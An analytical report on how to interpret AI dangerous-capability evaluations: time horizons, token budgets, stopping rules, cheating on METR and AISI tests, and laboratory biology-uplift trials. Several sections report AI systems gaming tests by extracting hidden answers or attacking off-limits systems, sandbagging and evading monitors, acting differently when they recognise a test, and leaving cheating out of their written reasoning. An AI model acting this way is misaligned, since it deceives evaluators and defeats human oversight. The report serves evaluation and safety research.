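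### Half the time or four times in five

The choice between a 50% and an 80% time horizon raises the same issue. A model that completes a task half the time has a 94% chance of completing it at least once in four independent attempts. An attacker who can retry without penalty can therefore use it on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and on even longer ones with more attempts. The 80% horizon better indicates what the model can do when it gets only one chance, though it would still fail one time in five on tasks of that length.

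AISI's trend estimates use the 80% time horizon. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The model would also complete some longer tasks, though less reliably, so the estimate isn't a limit on the attacks it could help with. A horizon with a low success rate is therefore a better basis for reassurance, but even a 50% horizon doesn't identify the tasks that a model completes one time in a hundred.

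Evaluators can't yet measure how far apart the two horizons are for the best models. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks weren't long enough to show where its reliability starts to fall.

### Failures that come from a small budget

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation under the conditions of the test, including the token budget. For its time-horizon estimates, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time, but on its cyber ranges it has allowed up to 100 million. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested completed the range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If an evaluator ran that range 299 times with 2.5 million tokens per run, every run would probably fail. The evaluator could then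 soundly conclude that the success rate was below 1%, but only for that budget.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper limit on how badly particular models will score on a measure of risk in a particular setting. To set this limit, evaluators must draw out the model's best performance on a substitute task and then extrapolate to the real one. The rule of three helps with neither step. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out a model's full ability, so they doubt that evaluators can complete the first step.

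For tokens, at least, evaluators can check by raising the budget. AISI found that success rates on its cyber tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time it doubled the number of tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. For the strongest models, the estimated 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. (The longest task AISI described in May would take an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.)

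A limit on tokens affects the longest tasks first. On AISI's cyber tasks and on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A low limit therefore stops a model on the long attacks that would most worry an evaluator.

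Retries don't make up for a small token budget. Forty attempts at 2.5 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt at 100 million, but a model that needs 30 million to finish will fail all forty. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that, for a given task, the number of tokens needed for a success varies within a fairly narrow range, and that 20 runs of up to 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Short runs can therefore show that a new model is better than the last, but they don't reliably show which new tasks it will be able to complete.

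More tokens don't always help. On a health benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) considers a single score good enough if spending more barely changes it. Otherwise, METR wants the measure to take spending into account. The AI researcher Noam Brown goes further in a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. He proposes that evaluators report performance as a curve against the amount of computing used, and that developers' safety frameworks account for realistic heavy use.

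### Simple tools and later versions

AISI also uses fairly simple scaffolding for its time-horizon tests, which lowers scores. In its work on larger budgets, it gave models a tool that condensed a run's history so they could keep track of it over millions of tokens. AISI couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement came from such tools and how much from the models. A low score from simple scaffolding might therefore rise with better software, as GPT-4 Turbo's did.

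The model may change as well, as it did between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, so a result applies to the checkpoint tested and not necessarily to the one the developer releases. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A new model's failure on one task is therefore weak evidence that the developer's newest models are less dangerous, especially if an older model that people can still use has already succeeded.

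### Models that recognise a test or hold back

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In 2025, evaluators at Anthropic and two outside organisations found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed this awareness about 13% of the time, for example by telling the evaluators that they seemed to be testing it, and that it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as earlier ones. Anthropic didn't think the model was trying to fool anyone, and suggested that recognising a test might simply make its ethical principles more prominent.

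Those results concern propensity. Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a model's score on a hacking exercise, especially when it has instructions to attack. For capability tests, the bigger worry is sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or underperform on purpose, in adversarial tests undetected by monitors that read its written reasoning. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can sandbag undetected, not that it does so by choice. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

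Still, the finding weakens a check on failed attempts. Evaluators could once take some comfort when a model's reasoning showed no sign of deliberate failure, but with Astra this is weaker evidence that a failure was genuine. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying at the launch that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder".

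In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. The newer models also did slightly worse on high-level biology tests, and thezvi raised sandbagging as a worry. The small drop could equally be due to chance or a real loss of skill, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. It may also be difficult to hide from a model that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test systems had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures.

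Running more attempts doesn't rule out deliberate failure. Suppose a capable model would normally succeed 30% of the time, but evaluators think there is a 10% chance that it would recognise the test and fail every attempt on purpose. That possibility raises the chance of ten failures in a row from 3% to about 13%. The chance of 299 failures in a row is still 10%, and more attempts can't lower it further. The repeated failures aren't independent evidence if they all come from one decision to hold back.

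If a model succeeded in three of ten attempts and held back in the other seven, its real success rate would be higher than 30%.

### When to stop testing

Evaluators who stop testing at the first success learn that the model can do the dangerous task, but if they use the same runs to estimate how often it succeeds, their estimate will be too high on average. A model with a true success rate of 30% succeeds on the first attempt 30% of the time, and an evaluator who stops there will record a rate of 100%. If evaluators always continue until the first success, the recorded rate averages 52% for this model and 4.7% for a model with a true rate of 1%.

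Stopping after a series of failures has the opposite effect. *Early Stopping*, in the documentation for AISI's testing software Inspect, lists a common way to save computing, which is to skip the remaining repeats of a question once a model has got it right, or wrong, several times. This is sensible for ordinary questions but risky when successes are rare. If evaluators stop after five failures in a row, they have a 59% chance of recording no successes for a model whose true success rate is 10%.

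One solution is to fix the number of attempts in advance. Another is to fix a stopping rule and use calculations that allow for it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend a sequential test. After each attempt, the evaluator compares how probable the results so far would be if the capability were present and if it were absent, and stops when the ratio of these two probabilities passes a limit chosen beforehand. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average than a test with a fixed number, with the same risk of error.

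AISI's optstop, a free tool that works with Inspect, stops testing when an estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes its Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible success rates and updates it after each result. The updated range depends only on the starting range and the results, not on the rule the evaluator used to decide when to stop. The method also prevents a single success from looking like a 100% success rate. If every rate was equally plausible at first, one success in one attempt leaves a 95% range of 16% to 99%.

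By default, optstop stops testing when the 97% range is less than five percentage points wide, or when further results have almost stopped narrowing it. Otherwise, the test continues to its planned end. If a model never succeeds, the range narrows quickly even if a rare success is still to come, so optstop treats the range as five times wider than it is when the estimated success rate is below 1%. For example, if there are no successes and all rates were equally plausible at the start, the range becomes narrower than five points after about 70 attempts, but meeting the stricter standard takes about 350.

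AISI tried the tool on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 tasks and ten repeats. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, and the average score changed by less than one percentage point. But these were public tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so the tests never triggered the tool's extra caution for rare successes, which Pilditch checked separately. In another check, using simulated pass-or-fail data, ranges that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

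Ten long runs are far too few to reach optstop's usual standard of precision. At a true rate of 30%, a range five percentage points wide takes about 1,600 attempts. The tool can still help by cutting unnecessary repeats of short tasks, which frees computing for more runs of the long ones.

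## Does a success count if the model cheated or the test was flawed?

A model sometimes reaches a test's goal by a route that the evaluators had ruled out or hadn't thought of. The evaluators must then decide how to score the run, and in June 2026 that decision changed one model's result by a factor of more than 20.

When METR (2026) measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In some runs, Sol extracted information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

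| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

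### Why the estimate moves so far

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of success on a task from how long the task takes a skilled person (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly in three attempts, reaches the goal by cheating in four, and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three of six) if the evaluators discard the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than this task, about equal to it, or longer, depending on the rule.

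How much longer depends on the shape of the curve. If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, a model that completes 90% of 12-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 108 hours. With one more success in every 20 runs, or 95%, the horizon is 228 hours. The longest tasks in METR's suite take a person about a day, so a horizon of 270 hours is far beyond the task lengths METR tested. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

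The shape of the curve is uncertain. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. No results exist to check the curve beyond the longest tasks.

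Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR normally runs each task six times, so Sol must have cheated in every usable run of those tasks. This is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of only 75 to 350 minutes. Discarding these runs also assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded in them as often as in the others. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, it would have failed most of those runs without cheating, and the estimate is too high.

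METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the 11.3-hour figure rests on the assumptions that reviewers caught all the cheating and that Sol couldn't have solved the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement because the developer supplied the scores, and no one can tell from a trend alone whether a particular model departs from it.

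In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but models can cheat on them too.

### How often models cheat in cyber tests

AISI measured cheating across its capture-the-flag tests and published the results in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

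All five models attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the rates in 475 runs per model were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to plausibly be chance, but the three OpenAI models could have the same underlying rate. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the way developers train their models has a substantial effect.

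Common ways of cheating were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. AISI used a language model to look for cheating and warned that this search may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

These are rates of attempted cheating, and a failed attempt doesn't raise a score, so the 14.1% is not the share of GPT-5.4's runs that produced a false success. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated in those results without being caught. This assurance is useful for cheating that reviewers can recognise, but it can't cover cheating that nobody noticed.

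### What a run with cheating is evidence of

People who disagree about how to score these runs are often asking different questions. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model has a particular skill has good reason to give no credit, because if a model finds the answer online, its success is no evidence that it could have worked the answer out.

That argument is weaker when the shortcut takes the same kind of skill as the task. For example, a model that breaks into the wrong machine during a hacking test has still broken into a machine. Cheating also doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill, because it may have taken a shortcut it didn't need. METR's usual rule prevents evaluators from crediting a model with an ability it hasn't demonstrated, but a "failure" under that rule isn't evidence of inability.

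Someone worried about misuse may care only that the model reached the goal, since criminals don't follow the rules of a test. This is a good reason to count the run if the shortcut would also exist outside the test. Real targets have published weaknesses, poorly protected neighbouring systems and configuration mistakes, such as the router fault that gave GPT-6.2 Astra an unintended advantage in Zero Energy. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a run in which the model found the answer in the marking software, because real targets have no such software.

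| What the model did | Evidence of the intended skill | Use to a real attacker | Outside permitted limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the answer from the marking software | Little or none | Little, unless the break-in itself required hacking skill | Yes |
| Used a published solution despite a ban on searching | Little | Considerable, if real targets have the same weakness | Yes |
| Reached the target through a machine that was off limits | Some, if the methods were similar | Considerable | Yes |
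| Found an unplanned route that the rules allowed | Strong, if it required the same skill | Considerable, if such routes exist elsewhere | No |

The last column covers a separate hazard, which is that a model may ignore limits that block its goal. Trying a shortcut is evidence of this propensity even if the shortcut fails. The danger extends beyond false scores, as when OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026.

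Some apparent cheating may come from misunderstanding the rules. AISI doesn't assume an intention to deceive, and some models described actions as allowed even though they met its definition of cheating. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But misunderstanding doesn't explain every case, because AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

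Evaluators have begun to measure how often models cheat. On CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The testing company Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for the same Claude model, and rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The first rate for Opus 5.5 is almost three times the second, so a model's cheating rate on one set of tests is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

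Telling a model not to cheat may not be enough. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an older example in which cheating occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended.

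We also can't tell from a low cheating rate alone, such as 0.8%, whether a model rarely cheats or hides it well. METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable, but the reassurance is limited because obvious misbehaviour is the easiest kind to catch.

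A run can therefore fail as a test of skill and still reveal worrying behaviour. A configuration error had made one task impossible, so the model could not have passed it, but its attempt to get into AISI's own systems during the task was a serious warning.

### Tasks that no model could pass

Faulty tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. A missing file may make a task impossible, or a marking program may reject a correct answer.

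If 10% of the tasks in a test are impossible, a model that solves all the others scores 90%. Excluding the impossible tasks changes a middling model's score only modestly, from 45% to 50%, for example. It matters more for a strong model, because a score of 88% becomes about 98% and the failure rate drops from 12% to about 2%.

METR says it does not report a 99% time horizon partly because the estimate would be sensitive to potentially broken tasks. If 2% of tasks at every length were impossible, no model could succeed on 99% of tasks at any length.

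Flaws in long tasks are especially likely to distort results because evaluators have so few of these tasks. If two of AISI's six longest cyber tasks had been impossible, a perfect model would have scored 67% on the six, which could have pulled its estimated 80% horizon well below its real one. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on those tasks, so they were all solvable.

A task that a model always fails is harder to judge. METR reports that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The scores alone don't show whether the tasks it always failed were difficult or broken, and more attempts don't help.

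The best evidence that a task works is a person having completed it with the same instructions and tools. METR has successful human attempts for most of its tasks, but for some it relies on an expert's estimate of how long the task would take, which doesn't show that anyone can finish it.

METR usually counts a run as a failure if the model cheated, so an honest success mistaken for cheating would be wrongly scored as a failure. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two automatic ways of finding suspicious runs, but both flagged many runs in which the model had not cheated. METR therefore used them only to select runs for people to review.

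### How evaluators can tell the cases apart

The main check is to read the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. Asking the model is much less reliable. In AISI's study, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reviewers also have to examine the model's actions, because its written reasoning often doesn't reveal the cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40%.

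METR uses software and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, then several people review those runs and correct the scores. Evaluators also need to read failed runs. In 2025, METR found cheating among the high-scoring runs in three groups of tasks, then read every run in those groups. It found many more cases because many attempts at cheating had failed. Reviewers are also most likely to find missing files, or correct answers that the marking program rejected, in failed runs.

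A rerun can settle questions that a transcript leaves open. Evaluators can close the shortcut and give the same model the task again. If the model succeeds without cheating, it didn't need the shortcut, but if it fails repeatedly, its original success probably depended on it. If a model still fails after evaluators have repaired an impossible task, the failure is evidence about the model. Repairs can make a task easier or harder, so evaluators should also rerun any other models they want to compare. They should keep the original transcripts as evidence that a model was willing to use the shortcut.

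These checks take time. A METR time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and AISI warns that pressure to test models quickly may make thorough verification difficult.

When doubts remain, evaluators can report the score under each rule, as METR did for Sol, along with the number of runs that involved cheating. The success rates under the most and least generous rules differ by the share of runs that reached the goal by cheating. For GPT-5.4 in AISI's tests, that difference would be at most 14 percentage points if the monitor caught every case of cheating. If both rates lead to the same decision, evaluators don't need to settle which rule is right. For Sol, the choice of rule could have changed the decision, because a threshold at a 40-hour horizon would be above METR's usual estimate but below the other two.

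Which successes it is cautious to count depends on the claim. An evaluator claiming that a model has a skill should count only honest successes, but one claiming that a model is too weak to be dangerous should also count successes by any shortcut that an attacker could use outside the test.

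## What does progress without completion mean in biology trials?

A model can carry out a whole cyberattack itself in a test, but biology still requires a person to do the physical work, so evaluators measure the uplift a model gives that person. People with a model may get further through the work than the control group but finish it no more often, and evaluators then have to decide whether that progress matters.

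### Each stage is a proxy for the next

Most evidence comes from cheaper tests of knowledge, protocol writing (writing step-by-step laboratory instructions) and troubleshooting. AISI reported results for all three in its December 2025 trends report. On open-ended biology questions, specialists with PhDs scored 38% and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. On troubleshooting questions about biology experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

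These scores measure how well a model answers an expert's questions. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer, and much of the model's ability can go unused in the process. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio. Leading experts averaged 22% on it, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices used older models, which probably accounts for some of the gap between their scores and those of the latest models.

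A written protocol is closer to real work, but a person who can produce one with a model's help may not be able to follow it. A laboratory trial directly tests whether they can, though it too is only a proxy for what an attacker would have to do.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

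### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Early laboratory trials were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025, with eight and ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large one. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025.

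The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

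Together, the five tasks used harmless materials to model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome, which the researchers chose before the trial, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

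| Task | Completed, with AI | Completed, internet only | Reached milestone, with AI | Reached milestone, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (pipetting) | 82% | 78% | – | – |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 75% | 64% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 29% | 24% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 18% | 9% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | – | – |

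The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group also completed that task about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was larger (80% against 63%) and statistically significant (P = 0.025). This result is weaker evidence than it looks because it is one of several comparisons and excludes people who dropped out, who may have differed from those who stayed.

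### How much the intermediate steps show

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The share of people who reached each step was higher in the AI group for every step except the final step of assembling DNA. A statistical model of these steps gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

The count of 21 out of 22 is less decisive than it sounds. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so a group that starts a task more often will tend to lead at the later steps too. Some early steps, such as starting a task or requesting any materials, also record activity more than ability. On the DNA task, the AI group made its first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group. Part of its lead therefore came from starting faster, which would help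 in a real project only if the later work also succeeded.

A milestone isn't always a step toward the final result. In the AI group, 14 people completed the virus task but only 10 reached its milestone, which was supposed to be easier. The researchers measured the milestone and the final result differently, and they lowered the standard for completion after the study ended, though before they knew who was in which group.

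### Why the trial could have missed a real effect

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to complete the core tasks. Based on pilot work, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. With about 150 people, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%.

Doubling the odds of completion would have raised the internet group's observed rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that increase. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 completions for a statistically significant result.

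The trial is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit but good evidence against the large benefit many people expected. If the true completion rate with AI had been the forecast 27%, about 21 people in that group would have finished instead of four.

The few completions also came disproportionately from a small number of capable people. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. The main outcome therefore mostly reflects what AI did for the most capable novices and could easily miss a benefit to everyone else.

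### What the estimate of 1.4 can support

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

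This estimate is post hoc, meaning the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results. There are usually many reasonable analyses to choose from, and some will show a benefit by chance. Hong and colleagues tried four versions of the model and got broadly similar overall estimates, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. A new trial with the same analysis fixed in advance would be a proper test.

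Until then, the estimate suggests that a modest benefit was more likely than none, and that a benefit of more than 2.6 times on a typical task was unlikely for those models and novices. It doesn't establish that AI raises success by 42%, or set an upper limit on what a more practised user or a better model could achieve. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

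Readers also cannot multiply the estimate across tasks. Multiplying 1.42 across three tasks would give a gain of 2.9 times for the core sequence, but the statistical model's estimate for that sequence was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling also assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, but participants' conversations with the AI models suggest that the help was good on some tasks and poor on others.

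### Does the trial contradict AISI's findings?

AISI had people without expertise write protocols for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer described this as "almost five times more likely", but odds aren't probabilities, and AISI's report gives only the odds ratio. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the ratio would imply 34% with AI, or 3.4 times as likely. If 50% had, it would imply 82%, or 1.6 times as likely.

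AISI rated feasibility on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that something essential was missing. It then checked selected protocols in a laboratory, which tested the instructions but not whether the people who wrote them could carry them out.

One result concerns writing and the other physical work, so they don't conflict. But the benefit was clearly smaller for physical work. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, about 19 people in Hong and colleagues' AI group would have finished.

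Differences between models don't explain the gap. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based problems with models that included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. AI made the novices about four times as accurate.

AISI's laboratory finding is harder to assess because the institute gave no success rates and mentioned no control group. It wrote that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (those involving physical experiments) with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues could have made the first claim about growing cells, since 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, but so did 42 of the 76 without it. They found no clear link between heavier AI use and success on that task. Even where such a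 link exists, the reason may be that persistent people both ask more questions and succeed more often.

The two sources agree closely on assembling DNA. AISI found that models could look up the right genetic sequences but struggled to design a complete construct. For example, they put the parts in the wrong order. In the trial, models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials for this task. It was the only task on which the AI group had a lower completion rate.

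### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the low completion rates is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from practice and can't easily put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly. If physical skill is the main obstacle, improving written advice will help only a little. This explanation fits the finding that participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group's confidence that the models were helping also fell during the trial.

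Other results from the trial fit it less well. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get pipetting right, but the novices who passed the trial's pipetting test typically needed five attempts with AI and eight without. More than half of the internet group also learned to grow cells to the required standard, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

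The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined how much this mattered for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 completed the task, so a lack of physical skill seemed to have stopped the others.

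But many of the 56 had requested several possible pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues checked laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their final attempt. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the physical step could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

That is an upper estimate, because the people who made the right choices may also have had better manual skills. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. Good advice could have turned a slight disadvantage into a large benefit on this task, but more than half of those with a workable plan would still have failed.

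The virus task points to a real physical obstacle too. The researchers supplied the DNA for it, so mistakes in assembling DNA can't explain why only 18% of the AI group completed it. (Some people never got that far, since they first had to grow cells successfully.)

Both explanations therefore account for some of the failures, but the trial can't show how many each explains. It also doesn't settle whether progress on individual steps leads to completion. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as suggesting a "positive trend", and Hong and colleagues think that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible for people who were stopped by the eight-week limit. On the DNA task, though, the AI group led at every step except the last, so an early lead can disappear when the remaining step needs something the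 model gets wrong.

If wrong advice was the main problem, newer models could change the result quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes in the transcripts and handle poorly written questions better. But they compared only the advice, not what novices would do with it.

### Trial results that lag behind the models

Luca Righetti, another of the trial's researchers, wrote for METR (2026) that developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. Participants could switch to new models from the three companies, but GPT-5 arrived with only about two weeks left. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. A team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year, at a cost of $1.9 million.

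A developer usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it can't run such a trial each time. Righetti proposes laboratory trials about every six months, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every model still predict what people can do. This works only if a developer can tighten a released model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once others have downloaded the model. Because safeguards take months to build, Righetti also wants developers to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

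The delay between running a trial and publishing it weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. If a trial finds that an old model helps a lot, newer models will probably help at least as much. But a finding of little benefit may no longer hold by the time it is published, because a newer model may have removed the obstacle.

As of early November 2026, no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The nearest substitute is a small planning exercise in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, an AI developer, compared how much its Beam model and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped a novice plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the results weren't statistically significant. The comparison is relevant to whether releasing Beam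 would add to the existing danger, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps beyond what a novice could do with the internet alone. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

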